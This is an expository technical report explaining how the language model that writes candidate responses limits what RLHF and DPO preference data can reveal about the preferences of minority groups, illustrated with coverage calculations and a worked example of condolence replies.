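# How the model that writes the responses limits what preference data can teach about different groups

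## How preference data is made

Preference data is a record of choices between responses. A person reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then picks the response they prefer. A dataset contains thousands of these choices. Developers of large language models use these datasets late in training, when a model can already predict text and follow instructions, to shift its answers towards the kind that people favour. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method is appealing because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

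One or more language models usually write the responses that annotators compare. This report calls them the response generator, or μ (theory papers use the terms sampling, behaviour or data-generating policy). The responses μ writes limit what annotators' choices can reveal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it. Others would like a secular reply, perhaps a reminder that healing takes time. To serve both groups, a developer samples replies from a model and asks people to choose between them. If the model almost never writes religious replies, the dataset holds no comparison between religious and secular ones, so it can't show that users differ in this preference.

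Here, a group means people who share a pattern of preference, whether or not they share a demographic label. These two sets of users are groups in that sense, so a churchgoer who prefers the secular reply belongs to the second.

### One comparison from start to finish

Preference data starts with a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model that set the pattern for much later work. Customers typing into a test page wrote most of the prompts, and hired labelers wrote the rest. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer dataset built from the conversations of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants wrote their own prompts, and the instructions invited them to raise anything they liked, something tied to their values,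 or something that people around them would dispute.

The generator then writes a candidate set, the responses that one annotator will see for that prompt. A set typically contains two to four responses, though the InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine. The generator usually produces each response independently by temperature sampling, where a setting controls how random its choice of words is. Because the responses are sampled independently, they can all be versions of the same reply.

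Different datasets use different models to write the responses. The responses compared for InstructGPT came mostly from the lab's own models, fine-tuned on answers that labelers had written, and some came from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues used 21 models from many developers, with up to four answering each opening prompt. According to Lambert, developers work on the assumption that the best responses to compare come from models in the same family as the one being trained. Models write differently, so comparisons between a closely related model's responses are a more reliable guide to the kinds of responses that will come up in training. Lambert adds that the need for such data "is not well documented", but the assumption gives developers an engineering reason to use their own model's responses, regardless of whose preferences they hope to learn.

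The annotator then ranks the responses or marks a preference on a scale, sometimes with eight steps, that runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. PRISM participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. On any of these interfaces, the winning response is only better than the others on the screen, and as Lambert points out, all of them can be wrong.

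A mourner who hoped for a reply that affirmed their faith, but sees two secular ones, may click on the warmer of the two, and the dataset records that click as a win like any other. The click may reflect a real liking for warmth, or it may be closer to what *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever features stand out and which may not survive a change of context. Either way, the click carries no information about faith. Kirk and colleagues did ask their participants to describe, in free text, an ideal conversation and what was missing, but standard training doesn't use such remarks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that most of the methods they survey take only pairwise preferences as input.

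Each finished record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 such records, so ranking four responses produces six records and ranking nine produces 36. In some pipelines an AI system replaces the human annotator. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how they balance human and AI judgments for their latest models, according to Lambert, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

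### From choices to a trained model

A record shows which response won but not by how much. To turn wins into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance that a person picks y₁ over y₂ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of one unit gives about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Only differences count: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

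The formula has no term for who is choosing. If half the annotators firmly prefer the faith-affirming reply and half firmly prefer the secular one, the best-fitting difference in reward is zero, the same as if nobody cared either way. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth.

A reward model is a network that scores responses so that the scores predict people's choices. Developers often build it from the language model itself, adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to minimise

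L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

taking the average over the recorded comparisons. The loss is small when winners score well above losers. A response that appeared in no candidate set contributes no term to it. The network will output a score for that response all the same, but the score is an extrapolation from the responses that people did compare.

RLHF uses these scores in a second stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which is to find the language model π that maximises

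average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood when this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model among responses of the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages a collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The exact solution is

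π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Training multiplies the probability that the reference policy gave a response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Suppose the reference policy affirms faith in one reply out of a thousand and gives a secular reply otherwise, and treat each kind as a single response. For the two to become equally likely, the faith-affirming reply's reward must be higher by λ · ln 999, or about 6.9λ. If the difference is smaller, the faith-affirming reply stays rarer, even when the reward model is fitted only to people who prefer it. When the reference policy is also the response generator, as it often is, there are few comparisons that could establish a high score for a kind of reply it seldom writes, and that kind of reply needs a higher score than others to become common.

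Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around: any language model π corresponds to a reward of λ · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so they could put the expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

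L(π) = − average of log σ(λ log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − λ log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

Minimising this loss raises the probability of each winning response relative to the losing response it was paired with. In the basic recipe, the reference policy writes both responses and people label them before training. Many developers would rather reuse a public dataset, and they may have no access to the model that wrote its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in reference policy on the winning responses. The stand-in is a different model from the one that wrote the responses, although it has learned from that model's text.

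DPO in this form uses offline preference data, meaning comparisons that are collected once and then fixed, so the model cannot get feedback on responses missing from the data. The reward model in RLHF usually learns from a fixed batch too. Developers who can afford it collect more comparisons later. Ouyang and colleagues note that they can repeat the cycle with responses from their current best model, and Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers new comparisons every week for six weeks. Later rounds add new responses, but these still come from the model being trained, which earlier rounds have pushed towards the kinds of responses that were preferred before.

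### Which people, and which responses

Every comparison involves drawing a person from some population and, separately, drawing the responses from the generator's distribution, μ(· | x). Researchers call both draws "sampling", so they are easy to confuse. Halpern and colleagues distinguish them when they explain that a learned preference model has to generalise from the annotators in the sample to the wider population, from the responses people evaluated to those nobody saw, and from the prompts in the data to new ones.

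The first draw has rightly received much attention. Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment in which small panels chose a favourite from the 21 models in PRISM on behalf of everyone else. Some panels were random draws of 10 to 100 people from samples that roughly matched the US or UK census. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated lower on average, and panels from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. Averages could hide this. In the US data, all-white panels appeared to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants did worse under them. Who is on the panel therefore matters, but every panel chose from the same 21 models, so the experiment could not detect a preference that none of them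 met.

Discussions of whose preferences a model expresses tend to focus on people. In a section on the question "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list the labelers, who mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73% of the time; themselves, who wrote the labeling instructions; and OpenAI's customers, who wrote the prompts and did not represent everyone whom language models affect. They do not list the model that wrote the responses for ranking. Four years later, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) sorted research on representing diverse preferences by what a model should do with disagreement and by whose preferences define success. The second criterion again concerns people, whether a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

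Recruiting more members of a group changes who annotates, but not how often the model writes the responses they would prefer. Suppose a developer uses the earlier generator, which affirms faith once in a thousand replies, and recruits 1,000 annotators who would all prefer such a reply. Each sees a fresh set of four replies. The chance that a set contains at least one faith-affirming reply is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%, so roughly four of the annotators can express that preference. The other 996 choose among secular condolences. With 10,000 annotators, about 40 can express it, which is still 0.4%. If the developer instead prepares one set in advance and shows it to everyone, which is the natural way to measure disagreement over a single prompt, adding annotators doesn't make the set any more likely to include an informative pair, meaning two responses that differ on the matter in question.

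PRISM also gives some evidence of what happens when the source of the responses changes but the person and their values stay the same. In the opening turn, participants compared responses from different models. In later turns, they compared two responses from the model they had just rated highest. Kirk and colleagues report that these later pairs were more alike in style and content, and that participants gave them closer scores.

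Survey researchers have long known that the options offered shape the opinions measured. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews an experiment on what people want from a job. Nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words fell outside a list of five options, compared with 1% when interviewers gave them the list. Annotators of preference data also choose from a list, written by a language model, which limits what a developer can learn about a group from its choices.

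## Coverage of what one group wants

How much a generator's habits restrict learning depends on what the developer is trying to learn. Researchers in reinforcement learning measure the restriction with a quantity called coverage, which compares two distributions over responses. One is the generator's, μ. The other belongs to a target policy π, the model the developer would like to end up with. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work with the largest ratio between the two:

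C(π) = max over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

A large C means poor coverage. If the two distributions are identical, C is 1. If the target would give some response half the time and the generator writes it 1% of the time, C is at least 50. If the generator never writes that response, C is infinite.

The maximum is over exact texts, but the examples below treat all replies of one kind as a single response. This can make coverage look better than it is, but not worse, because the ratio for a whole kind can't exceed the largest ratio among its texts.

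### One target instead of every policy

Global coverage, the most demanding condition, requires the same limit, C, to hold for every possible policy. For any response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the generator must write every response with probability at least 1/C. Those probabilities sum to one, so C must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that are 100 pieces long, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

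Fortunately, a developer doesn't need to cover gibberish. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a learner working from old data has no control over how somebody collected it, so uniform coverage is often unrealistic, but that it may also be unnecessary, since the aim is only to find one near-optimal policy. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for comparisons. Their method can compete with any target that the data cover, however badly the data cover other policies, provided that the true reward is among the reward functions it considers. (Song and colleagues show that DPO, unlike RLHF, needs the global condition.)

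The method of Zhan and colleagues also illustrates what happens when coverage is poor. It first gathers every reward function that explains the recorded choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then scores each candidate policy by its reward relative to a reference distribution, such as the generator's own responses, using whichever of these functions is least favourable to that policy. It picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose that almost no pair contrasts a faith-affirming reply with a secular one. Some of the reward functions that fit the choices well will then place a high value on affirming faith, and others will penalise it. The method scores a faith-affirming policy using a function that penalises it, and so rejects the policy. The learner can still be confident of doing about as well as the generator, but that is of little help to a group that is dissatisfied with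 the generator's responses.

### Two groups, one generator

To measure coverage for a group g, take the target to be the policy π_g that serves that group best:

C_g = max over x and y of π_g(y | x) / μ(y | x).

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a close precedent for applying the general theory to groups. It defines a coverage coefficient for each user and allows the target to be that user's own best policy. All the users in its setup compare responses from the same distributions, yet coverage can differ between them because they want different things.

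If the generator affirms faith in one reply out of a thousand, C_g is 1/0.999, or about 1.001, for a group that always wants the secular reply, and 1,000 for a group that always wants the faith-affirming reply. The same data therefore cover the first group almost perfectly and the second very badly.

An assessment of the whole population can miss this. If most people prefer the secular reply and everyone cares equally strongly, the policy with the highest average reward always gives that reply. The data cover that policy almost perfectly, so a theorem about the population's best policy can hold with an excellent coefficient even when what a minority wants remains unknown.

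### Counting informative pairs

The same problem shows up in a simple count. Suppose that a stance appears in a share p of the generator's responses. Two independent draws differ in stance when the first takes it and the second doesn't, or the other way round, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If a group supplies a share s of the labels on n pairs, with one label per pair, it gives about

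s × 2p(1 − p) × n

informative labels.

With 10,000 pairs, a group that supplies a tenth of the labels judges 1,000 pairs. If draws are independent, the measurements by Zhang and colleagues imply that p is roughly 0.04 for replies expressing traditional values. At that value, about 77 of the group's labels are informative. At p = 0.001, only about 2 are. If every pair contrasted the two stances, all 1,000 labels would be informative.

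If 80% of the group would choose the stance in a direct contest, 77 labels give a rough estimate of that figure, to within about nine percentage points either way, and 1,000 labels narrow the margin to two and a half. Two labels provide almost no information, because both will favour the stance 64% of the time if the true figure is 80% and 25% of the time if the group is evenly split. There is also a 14% chance that the group will see no informative pairs.

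Even these counts are high, because they assume that the stance is relevant to every prompt. If it is relevant to only one prompt in ten, the expected numbers fall to about 8 and 0.2. Replies that differ in stance usually also differ in length, warmth or accuracy, so some of the 77 choices will reflect those differences instead.

The formula can be used to compare recruiting more of the group with changing the generator. If every annotator belonged to the group (s = 1), the 10,000 pairs would yield only 20 informative labels at p = 0.001, compared with 77 from a one-tenth share at p = 0.04. To collect 1,000 informative labels from a one-tenth share, a developer would need about 130,000 pairs at p = 0.04 and about five million at p = 0.001. With independent sampling, at most half of the pairs are informative, which happens when the generator takes the stance exactly half the time.

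For a group that always wants a rare stance, C_g equals 1/p, so the number of informative labels is close to 2sn/C_g. At a coverage ratio of 1,000, about one in 500 of the group's labels is informative about what the group wants.

### When both replies take the same stance

At p = 0.001, the group's other 998 or so labels come from pairs in which both replies take the same stance. Suppose a reply's reward is the sum of a, which it gets only if it affirms faith, and q, which covers everything else about it. Labels depend only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. When both replies affirm faith, a cancels out, and when both are secular, it is absent. Every value of a therefore fits these labels equally well, and collecting more of them improves the estimate of q but not of a.

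When the two replies barely differ, the choice may reveal little about q either. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, describes choices between candidates of similar quality as forced, subjective tie-breaking that adds noise to the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss content that gives people no basis for a preference, such as a routine greeting. Annotators have to rate it anyway, and their ratings reveal nothing about their values.

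Ghafouri and colleagues propose to find unreliable answers by checking consistency, for example by repeating an item in a later session or changing its wording. A mourner who wanted an affirmation of faith could easily pass those checks by picking the warmer of two secular replies every time. Letting annotators say they are indifferent wouldn't help much either, because a tie doesn't show what reply they would have preferred to both. That option is also uncommon in human preference datasets, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because indifference seems to convey no useful information about the two responses.

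### A limit on every offline learner

A better algorithm can't fully make up for poor coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound that applies to any method working only from a fixed set of comparisons. They consider one prompt with d possible responses and people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The possible targets all spread their probability fairly evenly over the responses. In one version of the construction, the generator strongly favours a single response and rarely writes any of the others. Whatever method the learner uses, there is some target in this family for which its expected error, measured in the parameters that define the policy, is at least of order

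√(C/n),

up to a factor that depends on d. Here n is the number of comparisons, and C measures coverage on features of the responses, which can give a much smaller number than the largest probability ratio.

The bound implies that halving the worst-case error takes at least four times as many comparisons. A coverage of 1,000 requires 40 times as many comparisons as a coverage of 25. When the target is one group's best policy, only that group's own comparisons count towards n, and there are sn of these in the notation above. The bound contains a square root because the error in an estimated proportion shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant labels, which here are the labels on informative pairs. For a rare stance, that number is about 2sn/C_g.

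Zhan and colleagues had already proved a similar bound in 2023, of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, with C defined by the probability ratio. Park and colleagues have a version for individual users, in which n is the number of comparisons each user makes. Their method uses other people's data to help learn which features of a response matter to anyone, but only a user's own comparisons reduce the uncertainty about how much that user cares about each feature. That user's coverage coefficient multiplies both sources of error.

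Kim and colleagues state their result for a developer who samples responses from the model being trained. They add that if a different language model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is that model's. Someone who trains on a public dataset is therefore limited by the coverage of the models that wrote its responses, even if their own model writes far more varied ones. The bound does not apply to developers who repeatedly collect new comparisons from the updated model.

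These worst-case theorems show that no method can beat the limit on every problem. A method may still beat it on a particular problem if it has some other basis for guessing what a group wants, but the limit is serious for a developer who has only the comparisons.

### How a KL penalty can hide poor coverage

Coverage depends on which policy counts as the target, and much of the theory of RLHF uses a target that can mislead anyone interested in groups. The usual target is the solution of the KL-penalised objective, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/λ). Kim and colleagues use this target, as does *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), whose coverage coefficient therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the target towards the reference policy. If the reference policy also wrote the responses, coverage looks good partly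 because the target departs so little from the generator.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, call this property a "blessing". If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio of the target policy to the reference policy cannot exceed exp(R/λ). The property is an advantage for their goal of reaching the penalised optimum with less human labelling.

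Now suppose that a group's reward for a response that takes some stance is higher by 3λ than its reward for one that doesn't. If the reference policy takes the stance with probability p, the penalised target takes it with probability

p·e³ / (p·e³ + 1 − p).

A stance that starts at 0.04 rises to 0.46, but one that starts at 0.001 rises only to 0.02. The table compares these targets with those of groups that want the stance half the time or always, when the reference policy is also the generator.

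| | p = 0.04 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the stance under the penalised target | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Ratio to the generator, penalised target | 11 | 20 |
| Ratio if the group wants the stance half the time | 12.5 | 500 |
| Ratio if the group always wants the stance | 25 | 1,000 |
| Informative labels (n = 10,000, s = 0.1) | 77 | 2 |

Ratios of 11 and 20 both look acceptable and differ by less than a factor of two, but the numbers of informative labels differ by a factor of nearly 40. The ratio can't exceed e³, or about 20, so it would stay near 20 even if the stance appeared only once in a million responses.

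The problem gets worse if coverage is defined as the average ratio over the target's responses instead of the largest, as Huang and colleagues define it. The coefficient is then about 5.5 at p = 0.04 and 1.4 at p = 0.001, so the generator appears to cover the rarer stance better.

The penalised target hardly ever takes the rare stance, so a learner that knows nothing about the stance can still score close to the best possible value of the penalised objective. At p = 0.001, a learner that finds out nothing and returns the reference policy unchanged falls short of that value by only 0.016λ. But the group's average reward from the stance is then 0.003λ, compared with 3λ from a model that always took it.

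The theorems are correct about the penalised objective, and developers have good reasons for the penalty. But a small coefficient doesn't imply that the data show what the group wants. To check whether they do, a developer has to compare how often the generator expresses the stance with how often the group would like to see it, leaving the penalty out of the comparison.

Poor coverage is easier to see when the generator and the reference policy differ. Suppose the reference policy takes the stance with probability 0.04, but the responses were written by another model that takes it with probability 0.001. The penalised target is again 0.46, which is now about 456 times the generator's probability.

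The penalised target of 0.02 also assumes that the learner knows the group's reward exactly, so missing data can't explain why the target is so low. Xiao, Li and colleagues show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that the penalty passes the reference policy's imbalance on to the trained model even when the reward model is perfect. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority's preference has almost no effect on the trained model. They also prove that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same suppression in training for reasoning, where correct but unusual solutions stay rare even though they earn the full reward.

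Weakening the penalty helps, but it exposes the coverage problem again. If the developer halves λ, the same difference in reward is six times the new λ, and a stance that started at 0.001 rises to 0.29. The ratio of the target to the generator goes from 20 to 288 with no change in the data, because the target is now closer to what the group wants. The penalty also keeps the model's output varied, so lowering λ reduces that variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes separate controls for variety and for the pull towards the reference policy.

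Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model gives responses in the proportions that the reward model implies. When they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, this reduced their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 at λ = 1. But the practical version of their method keeps the ordinary penalty for any response whose probability under the reference policy is below a threshold, and responses that take a stance the reference policy rarely takes are likely to be below it. Changing the penalty also doesn't add comparisons, so at p = 0.001 the reward model would still have two informative labels from which to learn what the group wants.

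## Inferring preferences about responses nobody was shown

The strongest objection to the coverage argument is that models generalise. Almost every chatbot reply is a new text that no annotator has judged, yet reward models score such texts well enough to be useful. A ratio of probabilities for exact texts doesn't account for features that replies share, such as warmth, length or a mention of prayer. A model that has learned what people think of each feature can score a combination that appeared in no candidate set.

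### Coverage of features

Feature coverage is a version of coverage that allows for this. It describes each reply by a list of numbers, φ(x, y), and asks how much those numbers vary. Kim and colleagues define it by comparing two covariance matrices. V(π) records how the features vary among the target's replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and V(μ) does the same for the generator. The coefficient is

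C_φ = the smallest C such that uᵀV(π)u ≤ C · uᵀV(μ)u for every direction u.

A direction u is a single feature or a weighted mix of features, such as warmth minus length, and uᵀV(π)u is its variance under π. If any direction varies under the target but not under the generator, C_φ is infinite.

C_φ never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller. Suppose replies have ten yes-or-no features, each appearing independently in a tenth of the generator's replies and half of the target's. A reply with all ten features appears about once in a thousand replies from the target and once in ten billion from the generator, so the probability ratio is almost ten million. But each feature's variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.09 under the generator, so C_φ is only 2.8.

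Feature coverage can even be good for a response that the generator never writes. Song and colleagues give an example of three responses in which the features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃. If people's choices show that y₂ has a higher reward than y₁ by some margin, then y₃ must have a higher reward than y₂ by the same margin, although nobody has seen y₃.

Feature coverage helps with rare combinations of common features, but much less with rare features. For example, if the generator affirms faith in one reply out of a thousand and the target does so in half its replies, the probability ratio is 500 and C_φ is still about 250.

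The definition depends on two assumptions. The first is a shared linear reward, meaning that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are the same for all replies, including those nobody compared, and for everyone whose labels the developer pools. In theory papers, the features are usually fixed in advance, for instance as the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer.

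The second assumption is that the target varies in every direction. A group that always wants its faith affirmed violates this assumption. Religious content has zero variance under the group's target, so that feature adds nothing to C_φ, even if the generator never mentions religion. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a measure that avoids this problem. It is the distance between the target's average features and a chosen baseline, divided by how much the features differ within the compared pairs. If the baseline is a secular reply and religious content is the only feature, the measure is 1/√(2p(1 − p)), which is 3.6 at p = 0.04 and 22 at p = 0.001.

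### Three features of a condolence

Suppose that the replies to a mourner differ in warmth, length and religious content, each scored 0 or 1, and that a group's reward is

r = 1 × warmth − 1 × length + 3 × religious content.

Suppose a group's members like warmth, dislike long replies and care most about faith, and a reward model gives each of these traits a weight. If the generator never writes religious content, the weight on faith cancels out of every comparison, as it does whenever both replies take the same stance on faith. The data then fit equally well whether that weight is 3, 0 or −3. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but they measure the error only along directions in which the compared replies differ, so their theorem can hold even when the estimated weight on faith is completely wrong.

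Developers usually add some regularisation, a small penalty on large weights, and this sets the undetermined weight to zero. The model then predicts a 50% chance that a member will prefer a religious reply to a secular one that is otherwise the same, but the true figure is 95%. It can also rank replies in the wrong order. For example, it predicts a 12% chance that a member will prefer a long, cool, religious reply to a short, warm, secular one, but members would choose the religious reply 73% of the time.

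Real reward models may not be indifferent by default, because they start from a language model that already favours some answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of reward models on identical preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions favoured words about achievement and freedom more than the Gemma versions did, and words about love and relationships less. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

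The experiment used one-word answers and did not vary how often the training pairs differed on the values in question. But the result suggests that an undetermined weight can keep its value from pretraining. That could help a group, since pretraining text contains a great deal about what religious mourners find comforting. It could also hurt the group, and the comparisons can't show which has happened.

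A different problem arises when two features vary, but only together. Suppose the generator writes two kinds of reply, short secular ones and long religious ones, all equally warm. Because length and religious content always change together, choices reveal only the sum of their weights, −1 + 3 = 2. A weak penalty on squared weights splits this sum evenly, giving each feature a weight of 1.

| Reply | Group's reward | Reward model's score |
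|---|---|---|
| Short, secular | 0 | 0 |
| Long, secular | −1 | 1 |
| Short, religious | 3 | 1 |
| Long, religious | 2 | 2 |

The model correctly scores both kinds of reply in the data, so it would pass a test on held-out comparisons from the same generator, but it misjudges the other two kinds. Training against it rewards padding a secular reply, which the group dislikes, and rewards a long religious reply over the short one that members want most. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this pattern reward misidentification, where test error is low but a system behaves poorly once it optimises the learned reward.

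If the generator also wrote some long secular replies, a linear model could estimate separate weights for length and religious content, even if religious content still appeared only in long replies. Its scores for short religious replies would then depend on the assumption that religious content has the same effect at any length. The model still couldn't separate religious content from a trait found only in religious replies, such as a preachy tone, so members who rejected the tone would appear to reject the religious content.

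Length distorts real reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the models it tested preferred the more verbose response 60% of the time and the more structured one almost 90% of the time, and it looks for the source of such biases in the training data. This is evidence that models wrongly learn to reward surface features, but it doesn't show how often they confuse those features with a group's values.

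Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions that don't require a linear reward. The features must capture everything about a text that affects its reward, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in a comparison. The second condition, which they call latent positivity, is much weaker than requiring every text to appear, but both versions of the condolence example violate it.

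### DPO and RLHF outside the data

Song and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO and RLHF need different coverage when both learn from the same fixed comparisons, written by the reference policy. Researchers had often described the two methods as equivalent because both derive from the same penalised objective. DPO needs the reference policy to have global coverage, while RLHF needs it to cover only nearby policies, meaning those whose KL divergence from it is at most 2R′/λ, where R′ bounds the size of the reward model's scores. RLHF never moves farther than that, because the penalty would exceed any possible gain in score.

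Their example of DPO's failure uses three responses, of which the reference policy writes only y₁ and y₂. The reward that DPO assigns to a response is λ times the log of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. If the rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by the same small amount δ, their probabilities are too low by a factor of exp(−δ/λ). Since probabilities must sum to one, the remainder goes to y₃. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, y₃ gets almost 10%. This doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the first two rewards. But because the reference policy never writes y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

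RLHF avoids this failure because it samples from the model during training and applies the penalty to what the model writes. (Real language models give every text some tiny probability, so the penalty for y₃ would be very large instead of infinite.) Suppressing y₃ is useful if it is gibberish, but it could also be the faith-affirming reply. In that case RLHF would suppress it and DPO might start producing it by accident, both without evidence of whether anyone wants it.

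DPO can learn about unseen responses when they share features with the responses in the data. In the example where y₂ lies halfway between the other two, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the unseen y₃ while lowering the probabilities of both responses in the data. Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, after checking that those 50 varied in all 16 dimensions. The best response was not among them, but DPO and RLHF both made it more likely. In a second simulation with 500 responses, they removed the shared features, so that comparing some responses gave no information about others. DPO then moved probability towards unseen responses regardless of their quality.

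Language models fall somewhere between these simulations, and DPO appears to generalise less well than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same data, loss and starting model. The reward implied by a language model's own probabilities, which DPO uses, often generalised worse, especially when the wording of responses changed. This matters for a group whose preferred reply appears in the data in only a few phrasings.

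Song and colleagues proposed a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons but measures the KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model being trained. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 50.5% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. The fresh samples stop the model from drifting towards responses that the data don't cover, but they add no information about which of those responses people would prefer.

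### Discounting uncertain responses

Bounded scores and a KL penalty are an indirect form of caution. The method of Zhan and colleagues, which judges each policy by the plausible reward function least favourable to it, is an example of direct caution, or pessimism. Zhu and colleagues turn the same idea into an explicit discount for uncertainty. They score a policy by

estimated reward relative to the baseline − f × (distance from the baseline, relative to variation in the data),

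where the second factor is their coverage measure from above and f shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Without the discount, a learner can pick a response whose high score rests on a handful of lucky wins. They construct a problem with four responses in which a learner that simply trusts the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero.

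The drawback, according to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that pessimistic policies avoid regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high. This suggests that the caution should do the most harm to the groups that the generator covers worst, and we can test this with the numbers from the earlier example.

Suppose a learner uses a secular reply as its baseline and adopts a faith-affirming reply only if its estimated lead in reward is still positive after subtracting the usual 95% margin of error. If 80% of a group would choose the faith-affirming reply, its true lead is 1.39. With 77 informative labels (p = 0.04), the margin is about 0.56, so the discounted lead is 0.83 and the learner adopts the reply. With two labels (p = 0.001), the margin is about 3.5 and the discounted lead is −2.1, so the learner rejects the reply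 even if its estimate is exactly right. At this p, the learner would need about 13 informative labels to accept the reply, which means about 65,000 pairs if the group supplies a tenth of the labels. A group that prefers the secular reply needs no labels, because the baseline is not discounted.

The inference holds here, but only because of the baseline. Uncertainty about a difference in reward is the same in both directions. If the baseline were the faith-affirming reply, the whole discount would apply to the secular reply, and the two discounts would cancel if the baseline were halfway between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common features in the data as the baseline, because that lets the data cover more responses. The usual choice therefore favours whatever the generator already writes.

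Some practical methods have the same tilt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a regulariser and shows that it is equivalent to pessimism when rewards are linear. The regulariser measures uncertainty by how features vary among the starting model's responses, so it applies a large discount to any feature that this model seldom varies.

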